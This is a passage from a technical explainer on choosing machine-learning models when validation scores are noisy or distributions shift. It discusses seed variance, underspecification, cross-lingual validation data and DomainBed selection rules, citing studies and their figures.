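| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 | 46.0% | 7.0 | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 51.0% | 88.6 | 90.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 68.3% | 41.8 | 95.3% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 11.8 | 74.3% | 14.9 | 95.3% |
| ARC Easy (science questions) | 21.0 | 93.0% | 64.6 | 93.0% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 | 59.7% | 29.0 | 61.7% |

A ratio above 1 does not show that the models differ in quality. Among 25 equally good models with independent, normally distributed noise, the best and worst scores would typically differ by almost four standard deviations, a ratio of about 4. The usual scores on the two mathematics benchmarks have ratios below that, and their agreement is close to chance. Small models solve few of these problems, but the probability they assign to the right answer still distinguishes better training data from worse.

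SQuAD shows that a high ratio does not guarantee good predictions. It has the highest ratio in the table for the usual score, but small models predict the order of the large ones only slightly better than chance. A benchmark can measure differences between small models precisely even if those differences change as models grow. The ratio also uses the gap between the best and worst models, so one very bad model can raise it without making the others easier to rank.

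Reducing noise helped less than changing the score. Averaging scores over the last checkpoints of both the small and the large models raised agreement on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Using fewer questions sometimes helped too. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the 16 subjects with the highest ratios gave 2.6 points more agreement than the full set. Half of the 20 subjects with many known labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, so poor questions may partly explain the low ratios.

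But the small and large models answered the same questions. If a benchmark happens to contain many questions that suit one collection of training text, both sizes of model will score higher when trained on that collection, and agreement will be high even if the advantage would disappear on new questions. Measuring noise between checkpoints doesn't reveal this problem, because every checkpoint answers the same questions too. The signal-to-noise ratio can therefore help a developer choose a benchmark for small experiments, but checking whether a ranking holds on new data requires a second set of questions.

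## Models that tie on validation and differ on shifted data

Testing on a second set of examples from the same source shows whether a winning validation score was luck. But people often use a network on data from a different source, for instance when a speech recogniser trained on audiobooks transcribes phone calls. This difference, called a distribution shift, does not affect the choice of network if it lowers every candidate's score by the same amount. Choosing is harder when the shift lowers some candidates' scores much more than others', even though they tied on validation.

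*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) attributes many failures of this kind to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new examples from the training population. Suppose a network has to tell boats from cars, and every training photo shows either a boat on water or a car on a road. One run produces network A, which responds to the vehicle's shape, and another produces network B, which responds to the presence of water. Both classify every validation photo correctly. If the new data include boats on trailers, A still classifies them correctly, but B labels them as cars.

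### More validation data from the same source

If the source contains no boats out of water, A and B have exactly the same underlying accuracy on it. Using more validation photos would reduce evaluation noise but would not reveal a difference between the two networks.

Real sources usually contain a few exceptions. Suppose one in 10,000 photos from the validation source shows a boat on a trailer, compared with one in ten from the new source. B's underlying accuracy is then 0.01 points lower than A's on the validation source and 10 points lower on the new one. A validation set of 10,000 photos would contain one boat on a trailer on average, and a lead of one correct answer is too small to distinguish from noise. A hundred photos from the new source would contain about ten boats on trailers.

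D'Amour and colleagues give an example in which the tie follows from the mathematics. In a standard model of an epidemic, the number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

where N is the size of the population, S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. At the start almost everyone can catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this difference, but not β and D separately.

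The growth rate is 0.1 per day both with β = 0.2 and D = 10 and with β = 0.6 and D = 2, but infections peak at about 15% of the population in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. In the simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, parameters that fitted the same early data equally well gave peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, and the starting point of the fitting algorithm determined which parameters it returned. Counts from later in the epidemic or medical data on how long patients stay infectious would help distinguish between the parameters, but more early counts would not, however accurate they were.

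### The argument for underspecification

The general argument has three premises:

1. A training procedure can return many models whose accuracy on the training population is close to the best achievable.
2. These models rely on different features of the data, so their accuracy on another population can differ widely.
3. The procedure, including its validation step, responds only to accuracy on the training population.

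Arbitrary details such as the seed therefore determine which of these models a researcher gets. One of them might do well on the other population, but nothing in the procedure makes a researcher more likely to get that one.

The first premise fits what Jordan found on CIFAR-10, where fully trained runs made different mistakes but had almost the same underlying accuracy. The third is true of ordinary validation, though "arbitrary" may be too strong. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that a training algorithm can reach some solutions more easily than others. If that tendency is strong enough, every seed will produce a model with the same weakness, even if a better model exists. The second premise is the one researchers have to test for each application, because models can differ in ways that don't affect their performance on the new data.

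Underspecification is different from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicted cancer in the training photos, so the most accurate network for those photos had to use it, whatever the seed. In such a case, all the runs should fail in the same way. Underspecification therefore shows up as a wide spread between runs on the new data, and a drop in their average accuracy is not enough to identify it.

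In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 polygenic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants, to predict pressure inside the eye. People often inherit neighbouring variants together, so researchers group these into clusters and keep one variant from each. The 1,000 scores differed in which variants they kept. All of them predicted about equally well for British people, the population used for fitting. Their performance varied far more on people classed as non-British, and the rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.20). A widely used rule for choosing the variants did slightly better than random choice on the British data but no better on the other group.

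A low correlation is unsurprising when one set of scores is nearly tied, so the wide spread on the non-British data is more informative. The experiment shows that the first two premises can be true together even for a simple linear model. It provides little evidence about seeds, because D'Amour and colleagues varied the input variables instead.

They also analysed a simplified neural network whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. Two such networks with different random weights have nearly the same error on the training population, but for either one, a small shift in the inputs can be constructed that triples its error and barely affects the other. No draw of the random weights is safe against every shift, so a seed can be a good choice only for particular new data. These shifts are worst cases, but ordinary changes of source may be much milder.

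### Six seeds of a speech recogniser

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, September 2026) found a very large effect in Granite-Speech-2B, a modern pretrained speech-recognition model. The model converts sound into a compressed sequence of numbers and passes it to a language model that writes the transcript. Ginjala and colleagues fine-tuned it for one pass through 460 hours of clear recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

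Six runs that differed only in their seed had word error rates spanning 0.04 points, or four words in 10,000, on held-out LibriSpeech recordings. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, their error rates spanned 8.57 points. The standard deviation there was 18.6% of the average error rate, so the gap between the best and worst seeds was between a third and a little over half of that average. Choosing the seed with the lowest error rate on LibriSpeech would have meant choosing the one with the highest on Common Voice.

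This reversal suggests that LibriSpeech scores were useless for choosing among these six seeds, but it doesn't show that a good score there predicts a bad one elsewhere. If the two rankings were unrelated, the best seed on one set would still come last on the other one time in six. The lead of at most four words in 10,000 may also be noise.

Ginjala and colleagues checked several other explanations for the spread:

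- **Failed runs.** None of the six did badly on LibriSpeech, and a Grubbs test, which looks for a single outlying value, found none on Common Voice. With six values, this test can detect only an extreme outlier.
- **Difficulty.** Harder recordings leave more room for differences. On a harder part of LibriSpeech, the standard deviation between seeds was 4.7% of the average error rate, compared with 1.1% on the clear recordings. Difficulty therefore explains part of the increase, but most of it appeared only with the change of source.
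- **Evaluation noise.** They enlarged a set of recordings labelled by accent from 2,333 to 8,998 and compared the highest error rate of any accent group with the lowest. The uncertainty interval for this ratio became nine times narrower, but its standard deviation between seeds hardly changed, from 1.27 to 1.22.
- **Dropout.** They retrained four seeds with dropout switched off. This left 78% of the standard deviation in their main measure of unequal accuracy between ethnic groups, and 92 to 96% in three other measures.

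The noise and dropout checks concern gaps between groups of speakers, so they are only indirect evidence about the 8.57 points. This evidence is good for noise, because the accent ratio correlated at 0.94 with the overall word error rate. Noise is also an unlikely explanation because the Common Voice test set is large. Even if error rates on single recordings had a standard deviation of 50 points, the average over 16,398 recordings would have a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points.

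All the runs started from the same released weights, so the seed could affect them only through dropout and the order of the recordings. The order is probably the main cause of the differences between runs, though the researchers did not control variation from hardware arithmetic.

They repeated the comparison with a model four times as large and three seeds. The word error rates spanned 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice. More runs usually span a wider range, and six with the same standard deviation would span about 4 points on Common Voice. The larger model may therefore be more stable, but its seeds still differed far more on Common Voice than on LibriSpeech.

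The seed mattered less relative to sound compression when the training data was more varied. Ginjala and colleagues also trained the model with five levels of compression and compared the effects of seed and compression on 30 measures of unequal accuracy. After training on 460 hours, the seed had the larger effect on 23 of them. After they added 500 hours of more difficult recordings, it had the larger effect on only six. Because these counts only compare the seed with compression, we can't use them to estimate how far the spread of 8.57 points would shrink.

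The amount of training does not seem to explain the improvement. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clear speech increased the standard deviation between seeds by 37%, and three passes through the 460 hours gave a larger spread than one pass. Variety is a plausible explanation, but an experiment that tried to separate variety from quantity was inconclusive with six seeds.

### A thousand ImageNet runs

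The speech study used only six seeds, too few to estimate precisely how two scores are related. Jordan trained an 18-layer image classifier on ImageNet 1,000 times, changing only the seed, and tested every network on five sets of images. He estimated the spread in underlying accuracy as he had for CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Standard deviation of underlying accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
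| ImageNet-V2 (new photos collected in a similar way) | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.257 |

The variance of the networks' underlying accuracy was 57 times as large on sketches as on the standard images. A group of 50 networks will typically include two whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a percentage point.

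Scores on the standard set hardly predicted which networks would do better on the shifted sets. R², the square of the correlation, was below 0.01 for every pair of sets except sketches and renditions. For that pair it was 0.14, probably because many of the renditions are also sketches.

Noise causes some of this weakness. The measured accuracies on the standard set had a standard deviation of 0.118 points, and real differences account for only about 8% of their variance. Even if the networks ranked the same in underlying accuracy on both kinds of image, R² could not exceed about 0.08. The measured R² values were well below that, so the underlying accuracies are probably only weakly related.

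With a correlation of 0.1, choosing the best of 100 networks on the standard images would yield one about 0.06 points above average on sketches. The network with the highest underlying accuracy on sketches, if we could identify it, would be about 0.65 points above average. The effect Jordan found is therefore real but much smaller than the one in the speech study.

These results apply to runs of one configuration that differ only in their seed. Across self-supervised training methods, the correlation is about 0.6, so a validation score can help predict which method will perform better on shifted data while still being a very poor guide to which of that method's runs will.

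Jordan says it is unknown why the spread grows under a shift, but he points to a theory that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed for a simple linear classifier. If a feature never appears in the training data, training doesn't change its weight, so the weight keeps its random starting value, which has no effect until the feature appears in new data. The theory correctly predicts a larger spread on sketches than on ImageNet-V2, whose photos resemble the training images. It can't be the whole explanation, because the speech recognisers all started from the same weights and their results still differed widely.

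### Challenge sets for language inference

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in language models in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*. They fine-tuned BERT and similar networks, with ten seeds each, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested the networks on standard validation sets and on challenge sets, which contain examples written to test a particular skill.

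Scores on the standard sets were stable, but the best and worst seeds differed by about 4 points on HANS, a challenge set about sentence structure, and by about 10 points on a test of numerical reasoning. One of the standard sets contains kinds of text that were absent from the training data, and scores on it were as stable as on the others, so a change of source alone did not cause the larger differences.

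Zhou and colleagues split the variance between seeds into a part from independent errors and a part from errors that occur together, much as Jordan later did. The table shows the square roots of the total variance and its two parts for BERT, in points, so the squares of the last two columns add up to the square of the first.

| Test set | Standard deviation between seeds | Part from independent errors | Part from shared errors |
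|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (standard) | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Reasoning with numbers | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

Nearly all of the spread on the challenge sets came from shared errors. These sets often contain hundreds of sentences generated from the same template, and a network tends to get them all right or all wrong. In HANS, the most strongly linked pair of examples had a covariance of 0.278, the highest value possible with ten runs. Five runs got both examples right, and the other five got both wrong.

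Shared errors show that the runs really differ on sentences of this type. But a set built from a few templates tests only a few patterns, however many examples it contains, so a run that does well on HANS may do no better than the others on different unusual sentences.

Zhou and colleagues also compared scores across the checkpoints of each run. The rank correlation between any two standard sets was above 0.95, but correlations between standard and challenge sets were often low. Using part of a challenge set to choose checkpoints raised the average score on several challenge sets but did not reliably reduce the spread between seeds.

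### When every model scores 99%

Validation scores cannot rank models that have all reached the top of the scale. This happened with COGS, a 2020 task in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. Its validation set resembles the training data. Its generalisation set puts familiar words into roles they did not have in training. For instance, a name that the network has seen only as the subject of a sentence may appear as the object.

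*Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025), a thesis that reprints this work from 2021, reports that almost all the models scored above 99% on the validation set, but that their scores on the generalisation set ranged from 10% to 70%. Models that score above 99% differ by at most one point, so their validation scores can't reflect a 60-point difference in generalisation. The range covers different kinds of model, but scores also varied with the seed, from 54% to 73% across ten runs of one configuration.

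*The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that this ceiling had led researchers to stop training too early. The COGS paper had reported 35% accuracy on the generalisation set for a Transformer, the design behind most modern language models. The Transformer was trained with early stopping, which ends training once the validation score has not improved for a set number of checks. A network that already scores almost 100% on validation has hardly any room to improve, so training ended while accuracy on the generalisation set was still rising. When Csordás and colleagues ran the original program without early stopping, accuracy reached 65%.

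Other settings also had large effects that did not show up in validation accuracy. A Transformer represents each word and its position as two lists of numbers, which it adds together. Csordás and colleagues compared three ways of scaling these lists. All three reached 100% accuracy on the validation set, but they averaged 62%, 78% and 80% on the generalisation set. Their best version reached 81%.

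A developer who compares designs only on such a validation set will therefore discard good ideas and keep bad ones without noticing. Published failures are also hard to interpret, because either the design or its settings may be at fault. Csordás and colleagues recommend that every data set of this kind include a validation set for the generalisation task and a separate, preferably harder, test set. COGS had no such validation set, so they used its test data to study the effects of early stopping and scaling. This may have slightly inflated their 81%, but selection could hardly explain a gain of 46 points.

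They also advise developers to choose models by accuracy instead of loss. On the generalisation sets of COGS and another task, both accuracy and loss rose during training, because loss on the remaining wrong answers increased by more than it fell on the right ones. Choosing the lowest loss would have favoured an early, less accurate version of the network. Schneider and colleagues often found log loss to be a good basis for choosing, but their validation and test data came from the same source.

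### Reducing the spread between seeds

The COGS results also suggest that better training can remove much of the instability. In the original program, changing the seed from 1 to 2 reduced accuracy on the generalisation set to 2.5%. With the improved settings, the standard deviation over five seeds was one point or less. Conklin's runs differed by up to 19 points, but they lasted only 6,000 steps, compared with 50,000 for Csordás and colleagues. Stopping too early may therefore explain some of the spread in Conklin's runs, as with Jordan's briefly trained networks, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

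A small experiment from November 2026 shows that this kind of instability still occurs and that a network's design can reduce it. In *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, Goo, Yun and Jung trained networks on sequences of up to 40 digits, each from 0 to 4, to keep track of the remainder when the digits' sum is divided by 5. Over seven seeds, the basic network averaged 98.8% on new sequences of 40 digits, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. On sequences of 80 digits, the same runs scored between 33% and 87%.

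Goo and colleagues then changed the last layer so that it could use information from further back in the sequence. At 80 digits, this reduced the standard deviation from 22.4 to 6.2 points and raised the average from 69% to 75%. Seven seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but a reduction this large would rarely occur by chance. The benefit did not extend to 320 digits, where both versions averaged about 23%, little better than the 20% expected from guessing.

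The same change in the first layer produced the most consistent results at 80 digits, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points over three seeds. The results were consistent only because all three runs failed, with an average of 19%.

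## Choosing validation data when the test data differ

Validation examples from the same population as the training data can't reveal differences between networks that appear only on other data. A developer who expects a distribution shift therefore has to decide which data to use when choosing a network. Researchers call the training population the source and the population on which people will use the network the target. A large labelled sample of the target would be ideal, but it is often unavailable, and every substitute relies on an assumption about how the source and target are related.

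| Validation data | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training source | The shift leaves the best candidates near the top | None beyond ordinary validation |
| A third source | Candidates that cope with this shift also cope with the shift to the target | Labels from another source, and often extra training runs |
| A small labelled sample of the target | The sample is representative and large enough to overcome noise | Labelling, and fewer examples left for the final test |
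| Translated or simulated target data | The imitation keeps the labels correct and reproduces what makes the target hard | A good translation system or simulator |
| Unlabelled target data | Usually, that an input has the same correct answer in both populations | Target inputs and an extra estimation step |

### English scores and other languages

Networks trained on a task in English and tested on it in other languages are a good way to compare these options, because many of those languages have labelled test sets. Researchers usually start from a network such as mBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on text in 104 languages. They fine-tune it on English examples and, by convention, choose the checkpoint with the best English validation score.

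Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Use English Dev*, questioned this convention after comparing four papers that had tested mBERT on MLDoc, a document-classification task. The papers' English accuracies were within a point of one another, but their Japanese accuracies differed by up to 16.7 points. Keung and colleagues then fine-tuned mBERT ten times and chose a checkpoint from each run by English validation accuracy. Across the ten checkpoints, English accuracy varied by 0.9 points, while French accuracy ranged from 63.4% to 78.4%.

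They also sampled pairs of checkpoints whose test accuracy in the target language differed by at least half a point, and counted how often validation accuracy differed in the same direction (directional agreement). On MLDoc, directional agreement was 42 to 59% with English validation data, which is close to chance, and 90 to 98% with validation data in the target language. The table compares some of these figures with those for XNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

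| Task and target language | Agreement, English validation data | Agreement, target-language validation data |
|---|---|---|
| MLDoc, Spanish | 59% | 92% |
| MLDoc, Japanese | 42% | 98% |
| XNLI, French | 88% | 87% |
| XNLI, Spanish | 76% | 78% |
| XNLI, Chinese | 70% | 93% |
| XNLI, Turkish | 35% | 85% |

English validation data did better on XNLI, and for French and Spanish it was about as good as validation data in those languages. Keung and colleagues attribute this to the XNLI test sets, which have the same content as the English one because they are professional translations of it.

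Even so, agreement was below 50% for Hindi, Swahili, Turkish and Vietnamese. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning on English alone makes mBERT lose some of its knowledge of other languages, so that English accuracy rises while Turkish accuracy falls. With an agreement of 35%, a developer could choose the model with the lower English score, but would need Turkish labels to know that this works.

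Low agreement does not always reduce test performance much. In Vietnamese, the best of ten runs reached 71.3% with English selection and 71.4% with Vietnamese selection. In Thai, the figures were 55.3% and 57.3%. However, these figures leave out the bad runs, and avoiding bad checkpoints was the main reason Keung and colleagues gave for publishing results with target-language selection alongside the usual ones.

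### A related language or a hundred labelled sentences

In *Model Selection for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Chen and Ritter (2020) compared several alternatives to English validation data on five tasks and 25 target languages. For each task, they fine-tuned mBERT on English data 240 times, using 20 seeds for each of 12 hyperparameter settings, and kept 60 of these networks as candidates for the final comparison.

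Two alternatives were to choose by validation score in the most similar language with labelled data, or by score on 100 labelled sentences in the target language. Chen and Ritter also built a learned selector, a small network that compares candidates by their internal activity on unlabelled text in the target language. They trained it on pairs of other fine-tuned networks, using languages with labels so that they knew which network in each pair was better.

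The table shows the average gain over using English validation data, calculated from the scores for individual languages. Gains are in points of accuracy for part-of-speech tagging and points of F1 (a score that accounts for both missed and false detections) for the other tasks.

| Task | Similar language | Learned selector | 100 target sentences | Full target validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
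| Parts of speech | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Question answering | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Relations between entities | −0.6 | 3.3 | −0.5 | 3.6 |
| Roles in events | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Names, four widely used languages | −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 1.7 |
| Names, eight low-resource languages | 1.4 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Choosing a network with 100 sentences in the target language sometimes worked worse than choosing one with a large English set. For German names, the network chosen with 100 German sentences scored 3.2 points lower than the one chosen with English data. Chen and Ritter suggest that 100 examples were too few for the relations task because most examples contain no relation, and a small sample may miss some of the task's 18 labels.

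For the low-resource languages, the full validation set was by far the best guide, even though it had only 100 sentences. The gain was largest for Maori, where F1 rose from 28.2 to 55.6, and averaged 4.2 points across the other languages. None of the low-resource languages was in mBERT's pretraining data, which probably made English scores a poorer guide and the differences between candidates larger.

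The learned selector beat English validation data on average in every row, without any labels in the target language. Setting it up takes a lot of work, though. Chen and Ritter trained it on 120 further fine-tuned networks, and for the low-resource languages they used labelled data in 40 other languages.

### Translated validation data

Machine-translating validation data into the target language is cheaper than collecting real data in that language. Ebing and Glavaš (2023), in *To Translate or Not to Translate*, compared checkpoints chosen on English validation data, on a machine translation of those data, and on real target-language data. When the training data were also translated, the chosen networks averaged 67.3, 67.6 and 68.4 points, respectively, across three tasks in low-resource languages. Translating the validation data therefore gave about a quarter of the improvement that real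 target-language data gave.

The 0.3-point improvement is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds, about 0.5 points, although all three tasks improved. On the African-language name task, where real validation data helped most, it raised performance by 2.1 points, while translated validation data raised it by only 0.2. Translated validation data did not help systems that first translate each test input into English.

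Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Key ingredients for effective zero-shot cross-lingual knowledge transfer in generative tasks*, fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual text-generating network, on English summaries and questions with a range of learning rates. High rates made it answer in English whatever the language of the input, but slightly improved its English scores, so choosing the rate on English validation data led to the wrong setting. With the best rate for English, summaries for other languages scored 4.0 on ROUGE-2, a measure of overlap with a reference text, even after the researchers translated them into the right language. A lower rate gave 7.7.

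Across these learning rates, scores on translated validation sets and on sets in other non-English languages correlated with scores on real target-language sets. Chirkova and Nikoulina conclude that developers don't need validation data in the target language. Their evidence supports this for detecting gross failures such as answering in the wrong language, which almost any non-English validation set would reveal. Their target sets for question answering were themselves translated from English, so a translated validation set should match them unusually well. Translation helped much less when Ebing and Glavaš compared checkpoints that were closer in quality.

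### Unlabelled examples from the target

A developer may have plenty of target inputs but no labels for them. Importance weighting uses these inputs to make source validation data count as if they came from the target. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for networks that approximate physical simulations, gives the formula

target error = average over the source of β(x) × error on x, with β(x) = p_target(x)/p_source(x)

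The weight β(x) measures how much more common an input x is in the target than in the source. The formula requires the correct answer for a given input to follow the same probabilities in both populations, so that only the frequencies of the inputs differ. Researchers call this covariate shift. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that ordinary cross-validation on the source is biased under such a shift, and that the weighted version removes the bias when there is enough data.

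Weighting can require a lot of data to give a reliable estimate. For the network that labels boats on trailers as cars, such photos make up one in 10,000 of the source and one in ten of the target, so each gets a weight of 0.1/0.0001 = 1,000. A validation set of 10,000 source photos contains one of them on average, and one error with that weight gives an estimated target error of 10%, which is correct. But about 37% of such validation sets contain none, giving an estimate of 0%, and about 18% contain two, giving 20%. If the source had no boats on trailers, no weighting could reveal the problem.

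Other methods use a network's internal activity. Li and Murray (2023), in *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?*, fed sentences and their translations to mT5 and chose the checkpoint that represented the two least similarly. On two text-generation tasks, this improved ROUGE-L, another overlap measure, by an average of 4.1 points over choosing by source validation data. Their explanation is that a network that ignores differences between languages tends to answer in the wrong one. For classification, where the answer is the same in every language, they found that more similar representations went with better transfer. A developer therefore has to know whether greater similarity goes with better or worse transfer on the task.

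Guiroy, Pal and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Meta-Learning Generalization with Activation-Based Early-Stopping*, chose when to stop training using only a few unlabelled images (for instance, five) from a single target task. They stopped when the network's activity on these images began to develop differently from its activity on source images. This closed 47.8% of the performance gap between stopping by source validation and stopping at the best possible point.

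### DomainBed's three selection rules

When the training data already come from several sources, a developer can hold one out to imitate the shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared this approach with two others on DomainBed, a testbed with nine training methods and seven image collections. Each collection has several domains, such as photos, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers hid one domain for testing, trained on the others with 20 random hyperparameter settings, and chose a setting by each of these rules:

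- Training-domain validation sets aside part of every training domain, pools these parts, and takes the setting with the highest accuracy on the pool. It assumes that the hidden domain resembles the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains a network for each training domain, leaving that domain out, and tests the network on it. It takes the setting with the highest average accuracy and retrains on all the training domains. It assumes that the training domains and the hidden one are draws from the same wider population of domains.
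- Test-domain validation, or oracle selection, uses labelled examples from the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited each method to 20 looks at these examples and don't consider the rule a valid way to run a benchmark.

The choice of rule can change which training method looks better. Ordinary training, or ERM, minimises the average error on the training examples. Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, also penalises a network for relying on features whose relation to the answer changes between domains. Colored MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits deliberately coloured so that colour is such a feature.

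| Test accuracy | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| IRM, Colored MNIST | 51.8% | 36.3% | 70.2% |
| ERM, average of the other six | 69.5% | 68.7% | 70.7% |
| IRM, average of the other six | 68.4% | 67.3% | 69.0% |

On Colored MNIST, the methods tie under training-domain validation, but IRM leads by almost 12 points under test-domain validation. This is probably because colour helps on the training domains, so a strong penalty against using it lowers the validation score there. Training-domain validation then favours settings that lose IRM's advantage. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) similarly attributes the weak results of many methods on DomainBed to misleading correlations in the validation set.

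When results are averaged over all seven collections, IRM rises from eighth of the nine methods under training-domain validation to second under test-domain validation. Nearly all of that rise comes from Colored MNIST. On the other six collections, ordinary training outperforms IRM under every validation rule.

Colored MNIST also accounts for most of leave-one-domain-out validation's poor results. For ordinary training, this rule was 3.2 points worse than training-domain validation across all seven collections, but only 0.8 points worse without Colored MNIST. No method beat ordinary training's average by more than a point under any rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a training method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its hyperparameters. Training-domain validation remains common, and *HAROOD* (2025) reports that most studies of sensor-based activity recognition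 use it.

### When source accuracy predicts target accuracy

The best evidence for relying on source data comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, by Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021). They trained more than 3,000 models, most of them image classifiers, and plotted each model's accuracy on the source data against its accuracy on a shifted test set. After they stretched both scales near 0% and 100%, the points for many shifts lay close to a straight line. R² was 0.997 for 1,060 models tested on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10.2, a new collection of similar images. It was 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years, scored by their accuracy in the worst region. Most models lost accuracy under these shifts, but their accuracy ranking stayed nearly the same.

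Their candidates ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and the researchers also varied the hyperparameters, the length of training and the amount of data, from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set. For the shift from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, they found an R² of 0.996 across 219 models. Jordan's R² for the same shift was below 0.01, but his networks differed only in their seed.

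Under some shifts, source performance predicted test performance poorly even among varied candidates. In Camelyon17, a network must find tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from its training data. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging ten runs of each model did not remove this variation, so seeds alone can't explain it. On wildlife photos from new camera locations, R² was 0.88 for pretrained models but 0.54 for models trained from scratch.

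Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found negative relations between source and target accuracy on several real data sets, reported in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. The models that did best on the target were not the most accurate on the source. Teney and colleagues point out that researchers who keep only the models with the best source accuracy will never see this trade-off, because they have discarded the models that would reveal it. These examples don't show that negative relations are common.

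In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) trained 48 configurations of one type of small network for each of several biological tasks, varying the learning rate, size and regularisation. The rank correlation between validation and deployment error was 0.44 to 0.77 on tasks about the properties of molecules, including splits that put new kinds of molecule in the test set. It was 0.19 when the test drugs were absent from training, 0.01 for one protein task and −0.10 for another.

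In the task with the negative correlation, every protein variant in the deployment data was fitter than any in the training data, so the network had to extrapolate. The configuration that did best on the deployment data was four times as wide as the one with the best validation score and had about twice its learning rate. Its squared error was 20.6, compared with 22.9 for the configuration that validation favored. In the task with a correlation of 0.01, a better choice of configuration would hardly have helped, because in 18 of 20 repetitions none of the working networks beat always predicting the training average.

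Nagarsekar and colleagues hoped that measures of the trained network could replace validation scores when those scores fail. They tried measures of how sharply the training error changes around the final weights, and another measure, based on the network's internal activity, that takes less compute. Adding the activity measure to the validation score made the choice significantly worse in the task with the negative correlation, where the developer most needed help.

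### Holding out whole domains in 2026

DomainBed left open whether a better use of held-out domains could beat pooled validation data. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) designed a selection rule that uses held-out domains, developing it on two image collections and then testing it unchanged on two others. The rule first keeps the 16 of 64 configurations with the best pooled validation scores. It then leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the configuration with the highest average accuracy on the left-out domains minus the standard deviation between them, which favors consistent accuracy across domains.

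Over the 14 target domains of the new collections, the rule beat pooled validation by an average of 0.097 points, with each collection given equal weight. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.685 points to a gain of 0.960. The rule did better on five domains and worse on nine, with results ranging from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3. In all 14 cases, the rule had chosen a configuration with a better score for consistency across the known domains, so a better consistency score did not reliably mean better accuracy on a new domain.

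The extra training was considerable. One of the new collections leaves nine training domains for each target, so scoring 16 configurations with three seeds each takes 16 × 9 × 3 = 432 additional trainings, compared with 192 for the pooled scores of all 64 configurations. Each of the 432 networks also trains on one domain fewer than the final network will, so the settings that work best for them may not work best for the final network.

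Zaveri measured the target accuracy of all 64 configurations on the two collections used to design the rule. Pooled validation scores had an average rank correlation with target accuracy of 0.81 on the first collection and 0.94 on the second. Average regret was 0.9 points for pooled validation and 2.1 points for the plain leave-one-domain-out average, even though the leave-one-domain-out average had the higher correlation on the second collection. The correlations are high partly because both scores easily identify the bad configurations.

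Counting how often the configuration with the best validation score is not the best on test data can also exaggerate the problem. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) describes six hyperparameter searches for networks that outline structures in medical images. In five of them, the configuration with the best validation score was not the best on at least one shifted test set. But in one search over four learning rates, that configuration still had the highest average overlap score across three shifted sets of polyp images, at 0.757 compared with 0.744 for the runner-up.

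### A hundred target examples or ten thousand source examples

Suppose a developer must choose between two networks that are each right about 80% of the time. She can use 10,000 labelled source examples or 100 labelled target examples. If, on 20% of examples, one network is right and the other is wrong, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(0.20/n), where n is the number of examples. That is 0.45 percentage points for the source examples and 4.5 percentage points for the target examples.

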